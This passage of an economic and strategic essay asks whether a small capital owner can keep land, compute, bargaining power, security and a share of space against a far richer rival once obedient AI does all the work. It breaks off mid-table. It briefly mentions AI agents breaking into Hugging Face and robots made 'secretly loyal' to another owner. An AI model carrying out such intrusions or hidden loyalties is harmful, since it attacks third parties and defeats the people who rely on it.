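Whether people can keep the land they need depends on who pays for it. Suppose A stands for all eight billion people, owns no land, and needs 5 of the 100 plots. If A spends 1 percent of its wealth on rent, it will have too little land after about 28 years. If it spends its whole budget on rent, it will have enough land until about year 53. B could easily pay for the same 5 plots with a twentieth of what it already spends on land.

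People with no capital would be in trouble sooner. In an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin suggested that machines will at some point do everything people can for less than it costs to feed a person. Nobody could then live on wages, and people without property would depend on their government or on the generosity of owners like B.

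That generosity would cost B little, but B still has to choose it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that superintelligent AI systems could preserve humanity for a tiny fraction of their resources, but will do so only if they care at least a little whether humanity survives. If the AI systems are obedient, their owners have to care instead. Hundreds of millions of people are undernourished today, although feeding them would cost the rest of the world very little. A legal right to a fixed amount of land and energy, like the one Korinek and Stiglitz propose, would be more dependable than charity, provided B couldn't get it repealed.

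## Does the value of computing power lie in the amount or in the share?

Much of the electricity that A and B compete for will power computers. When obedient AI does all the work, each owner relies on computing power ("compute") for its thinking, so an owner with too little might make worse decisions than its rivals even if it has plenty of money. How much this disadvantage matters depends on what the owner uses its compute for.

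Some uses of compute are self-contained, such as getting medical advice, designing a house or making a film to watch at home. More compute gives A more of these, however much B has. Other uses are adversarial, such as trading, litigation, negotiation, persuasion, and finding or fixing software flaws. In these, A's result depends on how much compute the other side has.

Suppose A has a rare disease that one of 20,000 known compounds might treat. A's system can simulate 2,000 of them a day, so it needs ten days to check them all. If A and B both get ten times as much compute, the check takes one day. B's medical research speeds up too, but that makes no difference to A.

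Now suppose A and B both trade wheat. When a weather report comes out, A's system takes 10 seconds to work out what it means for the harvest, and B's takes 1 second, so B buys the underpriced wheat first. If both have ten times the compute, A takes 1 second and B takes a tenth of a second, so B still buys the wheat first.

Equal growth in compute can help the weaker side when a task can be finished. In a lawsuit with 1,000 relevant documents, A's system might have time to read 200 while B's reads them all. If both get ten times as much compute, both can read everything and B loses its advantage. The wheat trade has no such endpoint, because being faster always helps.

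A's share of all compute can also make A look weaker than it is. If compute follows wealth, B has 8.5 times as much as A in year 20. But B also has more factories to run and more contracts to negotiate. If it has 8.5 times as many negotiations, it can give each one only as much compute as A gives each of its own. To overwhelm A, B has to take compute away from other work.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

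For self-contained uses, A mainly needs to know what a given level of capability costs. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often slightly shorter than a word. In 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across tests and performance levels, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

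Those figures are prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens because they reason at length before answering. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues allowed for this by pricing whole benchmark tests. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and they attribute roughly a threefold fall to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same range. At a 10-fold annual fall, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

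In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman, also writing for Epoch, found the same figure by tracking the lowest price of reaching each level of performance across models and settings.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token for a fixed level of capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. Zhu couldn't establish any fall in the price per completed task. But the task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest options, so they can't show that Epoch is wrong.

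The estimates differ partly because Epoch tracks the cheapest option while Zhu looks at the whole range of models on sale. A could have its own AI find the cheapest option, so Epoch's measure is probably closer to what A would pay. That measure may still be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general, as Epoch warns.

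Suppose A's spending on compute grows 15 percent a year, along with its wealth. The different estimates then imply:

| Price change in a year | How much A can buy after a year, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 13-fold fall (cheapest way to reach a level of performance) | 15 times |
| 5- to 10-fold fall (cost of a benchmark test) | 6 to 12 times |
| 40 percent fall (list price per token) | 1.9 times |
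| No fall | 1.15 times |

In all four rows, A can buy more compute every year. But B pays the same prices, so A's compute still shrinks relative to B's by about a tenth a year, as its wealth does.

### How far behind are the models anyone can run?

A may not need to buy access from a leading AI company, because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable chips.

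Epoch AI compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best models overall. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag was six months on a stricter test, which requires an open model to score higher than the closed model it is catching up with. The real gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't prepare for.

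The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in computer security and about 7 months in a test of visual reasoning based on assembling IKEA furniture. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in computer security, down from the 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. It judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best open model at these tasks. CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

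Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think the newest open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

In a self-contained use, a four-month lag mostly just delays the benefit. A gets the medical advice in August that B could get in April. The delay could be fatal to a sick person, but A's advice still improves every year. In an adversarial use, A can't solve the problem by waiting, because B will have a better model by August.

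An older model can still help a defender. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What happens when stronger agents bargain with weaker ones

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents bought and sold real goods, such as a snowboard, on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee got a $100 budget and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them.

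Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know which version would decide who actually got what.

People's agents completed about two more deals when they ran on Opus than when they ran on Haiku. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The average price was $20.05. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

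The people with weaker agents hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect either, although Anthropic notes that instructions did affect how well agents performed in Imas, Lee and Misra (2025). It also cites Pentland, Pei and colleagues (2025), whose results on model size and negotiation were similar to its own.

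This was a small pilot with cheap goods and friendly colleagues, so the gap might be quite different between ruthless strangers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that better models are worth paying for.

Haggling over the price only moves money between the buyer and the seller, so if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, any gain to sellers would be a loss to buyers. Bargaining skill is positional in this respect. Better agents could still help everyone by finding trades that worse agents miss, but there is no clear sign that they did so here. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, while the other three markets, one of them also all-Opus, averaged 199.

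Opus 4.5 scores about 7 points higher than Haiku 4.5 on Epoch's index, which is close to the 8-point gap between the best closed and open models. If the index roughly predicts bargaining skill, A using an open model could do about as badly against B as the people using Haiku did against those using Opus.

Suppose A loses 12 percent on every trade, about what Haiku's buyers lost, and each year trades goods worth a tenth of its wealth. A's wealth then grows by 13.8 percent a year instead of 15. After 20 years A has about 1,330 instead of 1,640, and it may never find out that its trading losses caused the difference.

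A could avoid this by renting the best model for its most important negotiations. That is getting harder to do routinely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, though part of this may reflect harder tasks. Redwood Research found that, for tasks AI systems completed successfully, the cost relative to what a human would charge had not risen from one leading model to the next. But A doesn't need the best model for everything. If a better negotiator would save A $1 million on a contract, renting one for $10,000 is worthwhile, however many B can afford.

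### How long does supply stay fixed?

Renting a model requires chips to run it on. In the short run, the supply of chips is almost as fixed as the supply of land. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, and AI chips also need a kind of fast memory that only a few companies make. Data centres also need electricity, which can take even longer to arrange.

Until supply expands, B can outbid A for compute just as it can for land. If the two start with equal spending and B suddenly quadruples its own, A loses 60 percent of its compute and gets it back only once chipmakers have expanded supply to two and a half times its original level.

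Supply is now growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. It also reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing by a factor of 3 to 4. If supply tripled in the first year while A's share of the spending fell from 50 to 47 percent, A would have 2.8 times as much compute as before.

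That growth may not last. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total supply has grown because others were using much of that supply. Within a few years, the leading companies may hold so large a share that they can grow only as fast as chip production. Capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production much further would require dramatic economic changes.

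Prices in 2026 don't clearly show that small buyers are being squeezed out. Zhu's index fell substantially in 2025 but did not fall between January and July 2026. A shortage could explain the change, but so could a lack of new models offering better value.

Then, over the summer, the three largest AI companies all cut prices. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. OpenAI would be unlikely to do that if it couldn't meet demand for the model.

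Prices can hide rationing, since a provider short of chips may limit how much each customer can use instead of charging more. But Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that companies competing for customers were giving them usage-limit resets, which suggests that rationing was easing for ordinary users. Rationing may be much tighter for someone who wants thousands of the newest chips at once.

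### Who owns the chips?

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed. Epoch AI also notes that four or five customers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

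A company that owns chips may rent them to others. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its compute among its AI laboratory, its other businesses and cloud customers. A company that has built data centres to rent out loses money when they stand idle, so it has good reason to accept A as a customer.

A also needs only one provider to agree. If each of the five companies had a 50 percent chance of refusing A and decided independently, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time. But their decisions may not be independent, since the companies could all be following the same government order, or B might own several of them.

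Money can't always buy access to advanced chips. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia has designed weaker chips for Chinese customers. Even so, Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models in Epoch's 2026 comparison, so the restrictions haven't kept them more than several months behind. But these are large companies with their own engineers, and some may have rented chips abroad or trained their models on the outputs of American ones. A small owner might not manage as well.

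The owners of the best models can refuse customers more easily than the owners of chips can, because there are fewer model owners and a buyer can't get the same model elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, it lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased. If B develops the best negotiating model, B has an obvious reason not to rent it to the people B negotiates with. Open models don't fully solve this, because developers could stop giving them away.

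A can partly protect itself by owning chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A could therefore keep an older but capable system running without anyone's consent, at least until its chips wore out.

Suppose a rented model is worth 100 a year to A, costs almost nothing to run, and has only one provider. Under the Nash bargaining solution, A and the provider split the gain from renting equally, so A pays 50 if it has no alternative. If A's own chips can run a model worth 80, renting adds only 20, and A pays 10. A's chips therefore save it 40 a year even while it uses the rented model.

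This works well for medical advice or design, where a slightly older model is almost as useful, but badly if A and B are in court over who owns A's factories and the better model usually wins. A's own model might then be worth only 10 to A, and the provider could charge 45, or refuse to serve A if B paid more.

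## Can enough defence protect a small owner against much richer ones?

A court can settle a dispute between A and B over A's factories only if the loser obeys the verdict. B could instead send machines to seize the factories, or break into the software that runs them. Whether A can prevent this depends largely on how much it costs to stop an attack compared with launching one. Political scientists call this relative cost the *offense-defense balance*.

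### The price of stopping an attack

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote an example in which an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million. In that example, the defender needs about 33 cents to offset each dollar the attacker spends.

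Suppose A and B put the same fraction of their wealth into this contest, A into defence and B into attack. If it takes a third of a unit of defence to stop a unit of attack, A is safe as long as it has at least a third of B's wealth, or 25 percent of their combined wealth. The table shows how the share A needs changes with the amount of defence required to stop each unit of attack.

| Units of defence per unit of attack | Smallest share that keeps A safe | When A falls below it |
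|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Straight after year 0 |
| 1/3 | 25% | After 10 years |
| 1/10 | 9% | After 21 years |
| 1/100 | 1% | After 43 years |

Relative wealth still matters in every row, but when defence is cheap, a small share is enough to protect A. Each tenfold fall in the cost of defence keeps A safe for about 21 more years.

A can also spend a larger fraction of its wealth on defence than B spends on attack. If B spends 1 percent of its wealth on attack in year 20, it spends 139. If defence takes a third as much spending as attack, A has to spend about 46, or 2.8 percent of its wealth. But if both have to replace their forces every year, defence will take A's whole budget by about year 36.

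The case in the table's first row may be rare in wars over territory, since Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending. Cheap defence also discourages arms races. Jervis points out that a defender can answer a rival's new weapons with a smaller increase, so each round is smaller than the last. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm, peace is cheapest when defence has a large advantage. The states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large forces to deter each other and any wars they fight are large.

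The ratio is hard to know in advance. Jervis describes how Bismarck's short wars convinced European leaders that attackers had the advantage, so in 1914 both sides hurried to strike first, until trenches and machine guns stopped them. After that war, Britain and France expected defenders to keep winning, while Germany looked for ways to break through and developed the blitzkrieg. A could also overestimate either attack or defence, and might not find out until B attacked.

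### Fighting a larger force

The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much a larger force gains from its numbers. Suppose A has a machines and B has b, and every machine can fire at any enemy machine. A's losses per minute are then proportional to b, and B's are proportional to a. If e and f measure how effective each of A's and B's machines is, the two sides are evenly matched when both lose the same proportion of their force:

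f × b / a = e × a / b, which means e × a² = f × b²

A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of its numbers, a "square law" that Watkins derives. If B has 8.5 times as many machines as A, A's machines have to be 8.5² times as effective, or about 72 times, to match B's strength. If the machines are equally effective and A has 100 to B's 850, B will destroy all of A's and lose only about 6 of its own.

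Lanchester's linear law applies when the machines fight one against one, as they might in a narrow tunnel. B can't use its extra machines all at once, so it loses 100 machines while destroying A's 100. A's machines would need to be only 8.5 times as effective for A to match B.

Under either law, growth alone doesn't protect A. If both forces grow tenfold, A still needs machines 72 or 8.5 times as effective as B's, depending on the law, and B can probably afford designs at least as good as A's. A can gain more by controlling how B's machines arrive. Under the square law, A's 100 machines would destroy only about six of B's 850 if all 850 attacked at once. If a mountain pass lets only ten through at a time, A can destroy all 850 and have 39 machines left.

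### When growth on both sides helps the defender

Both of Lanchester's laws assume that a battlefield has room for all the forces on both sides. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the space to defend is limited, so growth in both sides' forces will often help the attacker at first and the defender later.

In this model of an invasion, the attacker chooses where to strike, and the defender has to guard every point because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker needs a large local advantage to break through, but only a limited number of soldiers or vehicles can fit at one point before they get in each other's way.

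Suppose A guards ten points, each with room for 100 machines per side, and B has to lose two machines for every one it destroys. With 100 machines each, A puts ten at every point and B sends all 100 to one of them. B loses 20 and the other 80 break through. With 500 each, A has 50 at every point, and the 100 machines that B can fit at any one point are no longer enough. The same model gives these results when B has a much larger force:

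| A's machines | B's machines that break through if the forces are equal | B's machines that break through if B has 8.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 670 |
| 300 | 120 | 400 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

Here, once A has 500 machines, B can't get through even with a million, because there is nowhere to put that many.

This is less reassuring if B can attack again. The model covers a single round of fighting, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say they haven't explored several rounds in depth, though they doubt that more rounds would usually change the pattern. In the example, B's first wave would wipe out the 50 defenders wherever it struck, and a second wave would meet no defenders there unless A quickly sent replacements. B could afford to replace its own losses 8.5 times as fast as A could.

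Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the argument with two campaigns from the Second World War. France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but didn't extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, the defence would plausibly have done better. In 1944 the Allies misled Germany about where they would land in France, so German forces had to spread out along the coast. Even so, Sword Beach was congested and the Allies could usefully have landed few more troops, so much larger armies on both sides would have helped the Germans.

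The threshold also rises if A has more to guard as it grows. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which was relatively safe as an island until it acquired colonies. It then had to worry about Russian expansion in Central Asia to hold India, and about South Africa and Egypt to protect the route there. If A's factories spread across 16 times as many places by year 20, A may need 16 times as many machines to guard each place as well as before.

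Missile defence may never reach a threshold. Suppose A fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting. Then 4 out of 100 missiles get through, or 40 out of 1,000. If four hits can sink a ship, A's ship is in much more danger when both sides have ten times as many missiles. A might in theory fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance of filling the sky, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, though both regard this as far from certain.

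### Finding flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to computer security. An attacker benefits from a flaw in a defender's software only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws the attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed.

Suppose A's software has 1,000 flaws. In year 0, A and B each spend enough to find 50 of them, and their spending then grows with their wealth.

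| Year | Flaws A finds | Flaws B finds | Flaws B can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 10 | 202 | 590 | 471 |
| 15 | 407 | 1,000 | 593 |
| 20 | 818 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 22 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A becomes much less safe for about a dozen years and then completely safe, even though B keeps getting richer relative to A. Once B has found every flaw, more money no longer helps it, but A can keep spending to find the flaws it has missed until it has found them all.

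This works only if the number of flaws stays the same. If A's software grows with its wealth, A will always find only 5 percent of the flaws, and by year 28 B will be able to find all of them. A could be safer if it ran a small amount of old, thoroughly checked software instead of buying a new system for every factory.

AI could help either side, because it makes flaws easier for both to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought in 2019 that better automated tools would tend to help attackers until the tools became good enough to find most flaws. They also thought automation might help defenders sooner, because if A and B use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so B will find fewer that A has missed.

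That effect is weaker if B has a better model. If A relies on open-weight models, which lag several months behind the leading ones in computer security, B may find some flaws months before A can fix them.

AI agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, and another AI model helped the company respond, so the incident doesn't settle whether AI favours attackers or defenders. A single unfixed flaw can be enough for an attacker, so A may not be safe even after fixing 99 percent of its flaws. A can limit the damage by keeping its factories on separate networks and making sure people can shut machines down by hand.

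### Defences that B's wealth may not overcome

Cryptography comes closest to making A safe regardless of what B spends. A secret key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra digit doubles the number of possible keys. A longer key costs A only slightly more to use but is far more expensive for B to guess.

An attacker who tries a billion billion keys a second needs about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. B becomes 19,430 times richer over 40 years. If it can also try keys 19,430 times as fast, it still needs about 550 million years, and A can cancel out the whole speedup by adding 15 bits to the key.

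Cryptography can also stop B from taking over A's robots with false orders, if the robots obey only orders that carry A's cryptographic signature. But a mathematical discovery could make some codes easy to break, and a large quantum computer would break several common ones. B is more likely to get around the code by bribing someone with access to the key, or by finding a flaw in the software that stores it. Even if B can't forge orders, it can still destroy the robots.

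Nuclear deterrence can protect a country without requiring it to defeat its attacker, as long as enough of its weapons would survive to do terrible damage in return. Suppose A is a state with 100 missiles, and each has a 5 percent chance of surviving B's first strike. If these chances are independent, the chance that none will survive is only 0.6 percent. B might therefore be deterred from attacking even if it had ten times as many missiles as A.

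B's wealth matters again if it can buy better ways of finding and stopping A's missiles. If improved sensors cut each missile's chance of survival to 1 percent, the chance that none survives rises to 37 percent, and A needs about 500 missiles to be as safe as before. Missile defences could also stop some of the missiles that survive. AI could improve both the sensors and the defences, though it might also help A hide its missiles.

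To deter B, A must threaten damage that outweighs what B would gain by attacking. That gain is mostly A's wealth, so A's deterrent may have to grow as fast as A's wealth, but not as fast as B's. Deterrence is less reliable when B wants only a small piece of A's territory, since A is unlikely to start a nuclear war over one factory. Nuclear deterrence is also of little direct use to private owners, who will not be allowed nuclear weapons.

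Finally, A may be safe because it isn't worth conquering. Suppose that to conquer A, B has to spend three times what A has spent on defence, loses everything it spends, and destroys half of A's property in the fighting. B can then gain at most 820 from conquering A in year 20. If A has put at least 273 into defence, a sixth of its wealth, the attack costs B at least as much as it gains. This calculation doesn't depend on B's wealth, so A would be just as safe if B were a hundred times richer.

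That safety would be expensive. If a sixth of A's capital earns nothing, A's return falls from 30 percent to 25 percent. If A still consumes as much as before, its wealth then grows by 10 percent a year instead of 15.

B might also lose much less than it spends. Under Lanchester's square law, an overwhelming force loses few of its machines and can use the rest again. B would lose even less if it took over A's factories through their software, which would also leave them undamaged. Or B might attack for reasons other than profit, such as wanting power for its own sake or expecting A to become a threat. B might also want A's land more than A's machines. In the earlier example, the rent on that land grows at 28 percent a year, much faster than A's wealth.

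### How often weaker sides win

Weaker countries have beaten stronger ones surprisingly often. Arreguin-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* covers about 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was far more powerful. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its win rate fell over time.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
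| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

Arreguin-Toft measures power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He counts a side as strong if its figure is at least ten times the other side's. He then halves the stronger side's figure because powerful countries usually have commitments elsewhere, which leaves an advantage of at least 5 to 1.

This measure makes the gap look larger than it is. A country with 3.2 times the population and 3.2 times the soldiers counts as about ten times as powerful. If B had 8.5 times as much of both as A, it would count as 72 times as powerful. Some of the wars in the table were therefore much less one-sided than a war between A and B would be in year 20.

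*The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) argues that a country's power depends on its net resources, meaning its assets minus its liabilities, and that population and GDP are misleading measures of it. A large, poor country spends much of its output on keeping its own people alive and in order. So some of the strong sides that lost may have been weaker than Arreguin-Toft's figures suggest. That would make their defeats less reassuring for A, because a firm that owns robots has no population to feed, and nearly all of B's wealth could be available for fighting.

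Arreguin-Toft thinks the two sides' strategies matter more than their relative power. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' summary of his evidence, the strong side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy. When they used opposite kinds, as when a weak side avoids open battle against a conventional army, the weak side won 63 percent of the time. Those wars also lasted longer, so the stronger side's expenses and political troubles at home had time to build up.

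A might not be able to win that way against machines. Robots don't lose morale, and voters wouldn't grieve over their losses, so B could keep fighting for as long as it could afford to. A also couldn't hide a chip factory the way guerrillas hide in forests and villages. Many of the wars were also colonial, and the local people had much more at stake than the empire. B could similarly lose interest in A, but a reinvesting owner that wants to keep A's factories permanently has less reason to give up.

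The data also leave out any weak country that surrendered without fighting. Countries that expected to lose may have given in, while those with a good strategy were more willing to fight. If so, the typical weak country was in a worse position than the table suggests.

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

Defending against an attack can cost far more than the attack itself. A Shahed-136, the drone that Iran used against American forces in the Gulf in 2026, costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). A Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs more than $3 million. American protocol calls for firing at least two missiles at a target, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US*, so using Patriots against one drone costs at least 120 times as much as the drone.

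If that were the only defence and both sides spent the same fraction of their wealth, a defender would need more than 99 percent of the wealth to be safe. OPB reports that after a few weeks of fighting, there were signs that even the United States might run out of interceptors before Iran ran out of drones.

The Sting, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs about $2,500, according to Just Security. That is between a twentieth and an eighth of the price of a Shahed. If one Sting always stopped one Shahed, a defender would need only 5 to 11 percent of the wealth, which is about what A has in year 20. If half of the Stings missed, the defender would need 9 to 20 percent.

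Replacing Patriots with Stings therefore matters more to A's safety than 20 years of falling behind B. Other defences are cheap too. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* notes that Ukraine shoots down some Shaheds with heavy machine guns and sends others off course by faking satellite navigation signals. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, says the United States has "flipped the cost curve."

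The Modern War Institute agrees that expensive missiles are the wrong weapon for cheap drones, but warns against judging all air defence by cost ratios. The aim is to be reliable when even one failure would be a disaster. It makes sense to spend $6 million on stopping a $50,000 drone if the drone would otherwise destroy a power station worth $500 million. But B can keep sending drones, and A can keep stopping them this way only while its money and missiles last.

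B would also choose weapons that A's cheap defences couldn't stop. Ukraine still needs scarce Patriot interceptors against Russian ballistic missiles. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced type in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four months of the winter of 2025–26. An owner who waits until war begins to buy interceptors may find none for sale.

Cheap attack can also help a small owner. Iran is much poorer than the United States, but its drones forced the United States to spend far more than the drones cost. If A can't afford to stop B's drones, B may not be able to stop all of A's either, so A might deter an attack by threatening to send them.

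### Who would protect A?

Few people today defend their homes with more than a lock, because they rely on the police and the army. Jervis expects states that are easy to destroy to do something similar by joining a larger and more secure unit. A could look for allies among other owners, or depend on a state.

In year 20 it would take eight or nine owners of A's size, including A, to match B's wealth. If defence cost a third as much as attack, three would be enough. By year 40 it would take 25, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. Jervis adds that when wars are quick, states have to find allies in advance. In 1870 Napoleon III wrongly expected to have time to bring Austria into his war with Prussia. Obedient machines could fight much faster than nineteenth-century armies, so A would probably need a treaty that committed its allies' machines automatically.

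Allies may also need their weapons for themselves. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how American demand for Patriots in the Middle East threatened to delay deliveries to Ukraine, even though the two countries had no quarrel there. The same could happen to A if its protector had to fight someone else.

A state can protect A more cheaply if it prevents B from building an army, because it may have trouble keeping up once B starts to arm. Suppose a state spends 1 percent of everyone's wealth on defence in year 20, which comes to 156, of which B pays 139. If defence costs a third as much as attack, the state can stop an attack on which B spends up to 467. But 467 is only 3.4 percent of B's wealth, so B could overwhelm the state if nobody stopped it from arming. The state would also have to be sure that the company that built its robots hadn't made them secretly loyal to B.

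If the richest owners supply the protection themselves, A has to bargain for it. Suppose A expects to lose half of its wealth, or 820, without protection, and protecting A costs B 20. Protection creates a surplus of 800. If they split it equally, A pays B 420, about a quarter of A's wealth. B could raise this fee by making the threat to A worse, or by attacking A and calling the payment a protection fee. A promise of permanent protection has the commitment problem described earlier, since B can ask for more once A has disbanded its own forces.

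If several owners could protect A and competed for the business, the fee would fall towards 20. A could also lower the fee by building its own defences, even if they couldn't stop a determined attack. If they cut A's expected loss from 820 to 164, the fee would fall from 420 to 92, and A would save money as long as the defences cost less than 328.

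## Does consuming now forfeit a permanent share of space?

An owner that overpays for protection can make up the loss by saving more, but it may have no way to regain a lost galaxy. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, and whoever settles one first may be able to keep everyone else out. If A consumes while B builds spacecraft, A could lose its share of almost everything beyond the solar system, with no chance to buy it back.

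If A waits, it could lose galaxies because they drift out of reach or because B gets to them first. Only B's arrival is a serious threat on the timescale of A's choices.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies far enough away recede too fast for anything to reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and roughly three of them become permanently unreachable each year.

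Three galaxies a year is an enormous absolute loss, but only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

If A waits 40 years, it loses less than a hundred-millionth of the space it could have reached, while its share of wealth falls from 50 percent to 1.4 percent.

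In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a different loss, the energy of stars that goes unused until space is settled. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives. Yet he concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk of never settling space by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a long delay loses far less than never reaching them. Ord rejects haste for a similar reason in *The Precipice* (2020).

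How much space a civilization can reach depends much more on its speed than on when it starts. The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a civilization limited to a tenth of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can. If A had no rivals, it could consume for centuries and still reach almost as much space, provided it eventually built fast ships.

These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. Ord explains that if the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilization could reach. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could tear even galaxies apart within a finite time, which would make waiting riskier.

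### Overtaking an earlier launch

Suppose B launches a probe at 90 percent of the speed of light, and A launches one ten years later at 99 percent. B takes L/0.9 years to travel L light years. A takes L/0.99 years, plus the ten it waited. They arrive together when

L/0.9 = 10 + L/0.99

which gives L = 99. Both probes get there 110 years after B's launch, and A arrives first everywhere beyond. At a density of 0.004 stars per cubic light year, B has a lead at only about 16,000 stars, out of roughly 250 billion in the Milky Way.

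A's higher speed takes more energy. Accelerating a mass m to speed v takes (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 90 percent of light speed γ is 2.3, and at 99 percent it is 7.1, so A needs about 4.7 times as much energy for each kilogram it launches.

Probes also have to stop. By the rocket equation in Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), even a perfect rocket has to start with 4.4 kilograms for every kilogram it brings to a stop from 90 percent of light speed, and 14.1 kilograms from 99 percent. A therefore needs about 15 times as much energy as B for each kilogram that arrives, and more if the rocket is less efficient.

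Overtaking gets harder as B's own speed rises:

| B's speed (fraction of light speed) | A's speed, launching 10 years later | Where A overtakes B | A's energy per kilogram launched, compared with B's |
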